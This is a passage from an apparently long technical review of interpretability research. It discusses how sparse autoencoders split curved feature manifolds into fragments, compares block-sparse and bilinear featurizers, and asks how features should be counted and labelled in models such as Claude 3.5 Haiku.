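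They nevertheless call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". Some latents respond to several unrelated parts of a manifold, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. According to their analysis, communities are clearest under capture or shattering, but the autoencoders they studied mostly dilute manifolds. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they had little success using correlations and Ising-style couplings on autoencoders for vision models.

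### Blocks instead of single directions

Block-sparse featurizers aim to keep a manifold together from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single latent with a block of $b$ directions that switch on or off together. Each active block $g$ contributes a point $D_g z_g$, where the columns of $D_g$ are its directions and the $b$ numbers in $z_g$ can be positive or negative. One version has the loss

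$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2.$$

The penalty depends only on the length of $z_g$, which removes the incentive to tile. A block with two perpendicular directions of length one can rebuild any point on the unit circle with a $z_g$ of length 1, and adding more blocks would not lower the penalty. An ordinary L1 autoencoder would need infinitely many latents to reach a penalty that low at every point.

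Fel and colleagues call this version the Group Lasso featurizer. Its encoder shortens every $z_g$ by a fixed amount and sets any shorter $z_g$ to zero. Two other versions keep the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ and minimise only the squared error. One of these, the Grassmannian featurizer, also keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. In all three versions, the length of $z_g$ represents how strongly a feature is present and its direction represents the point's position on the manifold, so the intensity can change without changing the position.

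Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks recover known manifolds, using data made by adding together points from artificial manifolds. They matched each manifold to the unit whose activity best predicted that manifold's presence, then measured how much of the manifold's variation the unit reproduced. They also tested two other recent designs with multidimensional units, SMixAE and MFA.

| Design | Share of variation reproduced | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
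|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The best possible score was 0.99. SMixAE allows only positive coordinates, so each unit covers only a wedge of its subspace. Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected whole blocks. MFA assumes that each activation comes from a single region, so it cannot describe the sum of two manifolds. MFA did much better when they added its regions' contributions, although they call this a heuristic without a coherent model behind it.

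Researchers compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation of DINOv3, a vision model, to a fixed accuracy using blocks of latents or individual latents. Much of the reduction with blocks comes from having fewer active units to list. With three directions per block ($b = 3$), 16 active blocks and 48 active latents both give 48 coordinates, but naming the 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, whereas naming the 48 latents out of 24,576 takes about 497. Larger blocks need more coordinates, so the advantage doesn't keep growing with block size. Descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block.

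Even blocks with 16 directions used about three on average, measured by stable rank, which is the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction. This measure gives little weight to weaker directions. For example, Fel and colleagues found one block in InceptionV1 that covers all curve orientations, while individual neurons and latents each cover part of the range. As the orientation makes one full turn, the block's contribution combines loops that go round once, twice and three times, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. If each loop is an even circle, the three loops take up six dimensions, but the stable rank is about 3.4.

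All these results concern images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not fit language directly. Their results therefore don't show that blocks would keep the manifolds for years in Llama or character count in Haiku from fragmenting.

### Blocks can split a manifold too

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian featurizer in August 2026 on 128 artificial features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved manifolds, such as circles, helices and doughnut surfaces. Together the features need at least 192 dimensions, more than the space has, so they overlap. Each sample contained four features. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each, and four blocks were active at a time.

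The featurizer was also compared with an ordinary autoencoder of equal size, including two methods for grouping the autoencoder's latents after training. The comparison used two datasets, one in which the features occurred independently and one in which some tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
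| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A single latent has only one direction, so it was bound to score poorly on curved manifolds. The grouped latents are a fairer comparison, and on independent features they close much of the gap. They do worse on correlated features because the grouping methods can wrongly group two features that often occur together as one manifold.

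Blocks still split some manifolds. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random seed and counted how many blocks it took to explain 80% of each feature's variation. Features needed one, two or more than eight blocks, and split features almost always needed two. Segments, spheres, helices and doughnut surfaces nearly always needed only one. The number for other shapes varied from seed to seed, but every feature needed only one block with at least one seed.

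The two blocks usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold's subspace rather than different stretches of the manifold, so reconstructing a point well requires both. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time and at first became more alike, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers think each block learns most from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

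Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't prevent splitting. Even with 128 blocks for 128 features, some blocks could be spare. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three line segments share a three-dimensional block, which would free other blocks to split a manifold. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active at a time, every feature split. The loss then doesn't favor keeping a feature in one block, because four features can use two blocks each without increasing it.

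In real models, nobody knows how many features are present at once, so it is hard to choose the right number of active blocks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained featurizers on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks. They describe these experiments only briefly.

A selection rule called Tournament Top-K reduced splitting on the artificial data. It considers blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with those of one already chosen. If two blocks keep competing and become similar enough, the one that wins more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated dataset, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

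Mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks in the same featurizer was less successful. The larger blocks were selected too often because they tend to have longer $z_g$, and correcting for size favored the smallest blocks too much. The best assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks achieve, but training didn't reach it, because once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

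### Latents that multiply

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change what a latent computes. Each of their latents multiplies two weighted sums of the activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)\,(r_j \cdot x).$$

The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the numbers in $x$ instead of $x$ itself. The loss is the squared error on these products, plus a penalty on latents that respond about equally to many tokens. This penalty depends only on a latent's relative activations, so shrinking them all doesn't reduce it. An optional version of the loss also requires the first few latents to reconstruct the products without the rest, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, which orders the latents by importance.

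Product latents can describe curves that single directions cannot. A circle of radius $\rho$ satisfies $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \rho^2$, and each square on the left is one product latent. Any weighted sum of these latents is a quadratic function, and researchers can work out its shape from the weights without running any text through the model. Dooms and Gauderis used the weights alone to find subspaces in which the first digits of years lie on an off-centre circle and shades of meaning of "new" form a triangle.

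For a feature in a plane, every product is a combination of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. Three latents can therefore reconstruct the products exactly at any intensity, and adding more would not reduce the error. But the penalty favours latents that respond to few tokens, so it could still encourage narrower ones. The few examples of intact manifolds don't show how often others split.

The products also lose the sign, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same value for every latent. Opposite points on a circle centred on zero therefore cannot be told apart. This is less of a problem for an off-centre circle, like the one for years.

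### What each method needs in advance

None of these methods needs to know which variable a manifold represents, but each requires other choices and assumptions.

| Method | What researchers must choose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by direction | similarity threshold or number of clusters | latents for one manifold form a chain of similar directions |
| Ising couplings | how strongly to penalise couplings, and when a group counts as low-dimensional | latents for one manifold affect one another's chance of being active |
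| Block-sparse featurizer | block size, number of blocks, and number active or penalty | each feature fits in the flat subspace of one block |
| Bilinear autoencoder | number of latents and strength of the penalty | quadratic formulas describe the manifold well |

Block size is especially hard to choose for language models, whose features differ in embedding dimension. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions, so blocks of three would have to split it. Blocks of six could hold it, but each could also merge up to six unrelated one-dimensional features. The tests that Engels and colleagues used on clusters could help distinguish these cases, because a block of unrelated features should split into independent or mutually exclusive parts, while a block holding one curved feature should not.

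## Should each fragment count as a feature?

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the character count on one curve, and a crosscoder covers that curve with ten latents. Whether this is one feature or ten depends on the definition of "feature", and researchers use the word for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary entries and parts of circuits, and attributes the different uses to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

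*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) defines a feature as a unit of the autoencoder, so every fragment counts as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as any representation in the model that corresponds to a concept people can understand, whether it is a direction or a manifold. The whole curve fits that definition, but a single stretch of it might too, since "about 45 characters" is also a concept people can understand.

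### The whole manifold as the feature

Bhalla and colleagues want interpretability research to treat geometric objects as its basic units. They argue that a latent on a curve has a geometric meaning only together with the other latents that cover the curve. They believe ignoring this explains several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including unstable dictionaries, unreliable steering and misleading automatic labels. But they use sums of manifolds as a working model of activations, and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

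Engels and colleagues count features by their geometry. They treat the weekday circle as one feature, but would count seven if each day had its own direction perpendicular to the others.

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. A feature that is only present or absent has one value. The years of the twentieth century form an interval, and the dates of the year form a loop. Modell and colleagues hypothesise that a network gives each value its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. An interval then becomes a curve, and seven separate values become seven points. Under this definition, the weekdays could be one feature even if their directions were all perpendicular to each other. The drawback is that researchers choose which values belong together, and the definition alone would also let them group all dog breeds into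 one feature.

It is harder to say whether a year is one feature or two. If all the years of a century are equally common, knowing the decade doesn't help predict the final digit. A network that stored decade and digit in separate subspaces would therefore have two features by Engels and colleagues' test. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for numbers uses circles with periods of 100 and 10, and an exact position on the larger circle also determines the final digit. The two circles then share $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information. If noise blurred the position on the larger circle evenly over ten years, they would share none. The number of features can thus depend on how precisely the network stores the year.

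### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the latents as two correct ways to describe a token's character count. The count is a position along Haiku's curve, and also a pattern of activation across two or three neighbouring latents.

They describe the count in four ways. The latents helped them get oriented, the six-dimensional subspace was best for interventions, the curve showed how Haiku builds and uses the count, and the classifiers for each count helped them analyse attention heads. When they describe the count as a curve, the point on it nearest to the activation gives Haiku's estimate, and the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace gives Haiku's confidence in that estimate.

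The case for treating the two descriptions as equivalent is strongest for the character count, because the ten latents closely rebuild the average curve. The descriptions should also be equivalent for weekdays if mixtures of neighbouring latents can reproduce times such as "very late on Monday". But a final-digit latent marks a place on the circle of final digits, not on the timeline of years, so researchers have to find the right curve before the two descriptions match.

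If both descriptions are valid, the number of features depends on which one a researcher uses.

### No canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues ask whether an autoencoder's latents could be canonical units, which would have to form a set that is unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves out no features) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). They conclude from their stitching and meta-autoencoder experiments that no single dictionary width provides such a set. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, so their conclusion is compatible with the view that manifolds are the real features and autoencoders fail to isolate them.

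Haiku's character-count latents come closest to being unique, since dictionaries of different sizes contain similar ones. They are less clearly atomic, because some also depend on the line width. Seven weekday latents on a flat circle could represent every day, but they would not be atomic by the meta-autoencoder's test. Latents for final digits on a circle would not be atomic by that test either, and they are incomplete without latents for the decade.

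Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. For example, detecting any mention of a day of the week might need only one latent that is active on all seven days, while changing Monday to Tuesday requires latents that tell the days apart. This advice is sensible, but they have no method for predicting the best width. They also studied only GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not test very large dictionaries.

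### Fragments that the network reads separately

A fragment would more plausibly count as a feature if the network used it separately from the rest of the manifold. Chris Olah raises a related question in Anthropic's post on multidimensional features. Counting every ray through a manifold as a feature would give infinitely many features, so he asks whether a manifold might have a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describe it especially naturally. He doesn't say what would make a basis natural, but one possible standard is whether later parts of the network use its features separately.

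This standard is stricter than the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which requires only that intervening on a feature change the related behaviour. Both a whole curve and a single latent can meet the weaker standard.

Values are easier to read separately when they are farther apart. Suppose a neuron's weights point towards one value on a flat circle centred on zero, and its input is 1 at that value. Its input at each neighbouring value is then the cosine of the angle between the two. For seven weekdays this is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates one day with a wide margin. For ten final digits it is 0.81, which leaves a smaller margin. For 24 tiles it is 0.97, and a small change in the feature's intensity could make the neuron miss its own value or respond to the next one.

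The best evidence that a model reads fragments separately comes from final digits. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed latents for numbers ending in 6, Haiku's path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Haiku therefore seems to use the final digit separately from the magnitude, and latents for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, suggest that it may also use individual digits separately. Engels and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2023), who found one-dimensional features that are each active on all numbers with a particular final digit. But these results concern numbers in general, and latents for years might work differently.

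Haiku's boundary heads, by contrast, rotate the whole character-count curve by one offset. Nothing in that mechanism uses the stretch from 35 to 55 characters as a unit, so by this standard the ten latents are not ten features. The question is open for weekdays. Interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that the model uses the circle to calculate with days, but another part of the network could respond only to Friday, for example in texts about Good Friday.

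Suvorikova and colleagues provide a way to measure whether later layers distinguish two latents. If those layers act on the activation as a fixed linear map $J$, the similarity between the effects of removing each latent is

$$s = \rho \,\cos(J d_1,\, J d_2),$$

where $\rho$ measures how much the latents' activations overlap. Two tiles that are never active together have $\rho = 0$, so $s$ is zero even if later layers respond to both in the same way. The cosine is more useful here. If it is near 1, the later layers don't distinguish the two directions, and there is little reason to count two features. A low cosine shows that they do distinguish them, but they could be distinguishing positions on a curve that they read as a whole.

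### Stability, simplicity and prediction

Whether a latent recurs across dictionaries is a weaker criterion for counting it as a feature than whether the network uses it separately. Weekday and final-digit latents should recur simply because these variables have few common values, and the character-count latents do recur. If a fragment didn't recur, that would be a reason not to count it as a feature, but recurrence doesn't show that the network uses the fragment as a unit.

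The manifold has a shorter description in all three cases, by different amounts. If a direction takes $n$ numbers to write down, seven weekday latents take $7n$, while a flat circle takes $2n$ plus seven angles. The real reduction is smaller, because Modell and colleagues found that the weekday loop in Mistral 7B also bends through a third dimension. Ten character-count latents take $10n$, compared with $6n$ for the subspace plus six coordinates for each of the 150 counts. Thirty latents for decades and final digits take $30n$, compared with $9n$ if Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine coordinates also fit years. The rules for using these quantities can also be simpler, which reduces the complexity tax. But a short description mainly benefits the people who read it, and the network may not compute in the simplest way.

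Interventions can test the descriptions more directly when the descriptions predict different results. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation from Wednesday to Thursday in small steps, and the probabilities of the next words changed smoothly. This doesn't favour the circle over seven separate features, because small changes in activation normally cause small changes in output under either description.

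Adding the directions for two days would be more informative. If the weekdays lie on a flat circle centred on zero, adding Wednesday's direction to an activation for Monday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday, with 1.25 times the usual length. If the model reads the circle as a whole, it should then complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Thursday". If Monday and Wednesday are separate features, it should split its prediction between "Wednesday" and "Friday". The prediction is less certain if the circle is off-centre or bends through a third dimension, because the sum then no longer points exactly at Tuesday.

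The same test works for final digits, where adding the vectors for 6 and 8 gives 7. It is much less useful for neighbouring character-count latents, because adding equal amounts of the latents for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 should give a count of about 50 whether we treat them as two overlapping ranges or as parts of one curve.

### What "N features" can mean

Suppose a dictionary has ten latents for the character count, 20 for decades, ten for the final digits of years and seven for weekdays. Counting each latent as a feature gives 47 features. Counting each manifold gives three, or four if the decade and final digit of a year are separate manifolds. Counting each value gives 356 (150 character counts, 199 years and seven weekdays). The number of features in a dictionary is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what was counted as a feature.

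Michaud and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting latents and discovered features separately. But they count a feature as discovered if it has at least one latent. The character count would therefore count as discovered even if a dictionary had only the latent for 35 to 55 characters and missed most of the curve. A more informative report would give the number of latents, the number of groups they form and how much of each manifold a group covers.

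Mixing units can also distort estimates of how many features remain to be found. In another post in the Anthropic update, Olah says that one autoencoder resolved 13 million features. He estimates that at least a hundred times as many remain, because Claude has information about individual streets and coffee shops in San Francisco for which the autoencoder has no latents. This compares the number of latents with the number of things Claude has information about. If some of the latents are fragments of manifolds, the autoencoder has found fewer than 13 million such things, and the ratio of missing to found features is larger than the comparison suggests.

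### Labels and coverage scores

In the same update, Nicholas Turner and colleagues distinguish specificity from sensitivity. Specificity is the chance that the labelled concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. A fragment with a broad label can score high on specificity but low on sensitivity, because the label also covers many cases where the latent is inactive. The table assumes that every value is equally common and that each latent is active for exactly the values in its own range.

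| Latent is active on | Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts of 35 to 55 | "characters on the current line" | 100% | 14% |
| years ending in 7 | "years" | 100% | 10% |
| Tuesday | "days of the week" | 100% | 14% |

The low sensitivity would make each latent look like a poor detector, even though the group could detect the concept every time. Labeling each latent with only its range would raise the sensitivity to 100%, but would hide how the latents are related. A useful label for a fragment gives both the variable and the range, such as "characters on the current line, 35 to 55".

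The length of the scored text also affects how well a latent appears to detect a concept. Turner and colleagues had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to passages of 128 tokens, and counted a latent as having detected the concept if it was active anywhere in the passage. At about four characters per token, a passage fills about six lines of 80 characters. Nearly every passage of wrapped text would therefore include character counts between 35 and 55, so a latent active in that range would appear to detect the character count almost perfectly. By contrast, a passage that mentions only one weekday would activate only one of the seven weekday latents.

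Turner and colleagues found that labels did not perfectly describe the latents they tested, and they found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. Those concepts were not known to be manifolds, so a latent that covers only part of a concept could represent a subtype instead of a tile of a manifold.

Better labels may require experiments as well as examples, as they did for Haiku's newline latents. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help. An agent could write texts that vary one quantity at a time, plot each latent's tuning curve, and group latents that respond to the same quantity under one label. It would still need to guess which quantity to vary, which is easier for dates and line positions than for most of what a language model represents.
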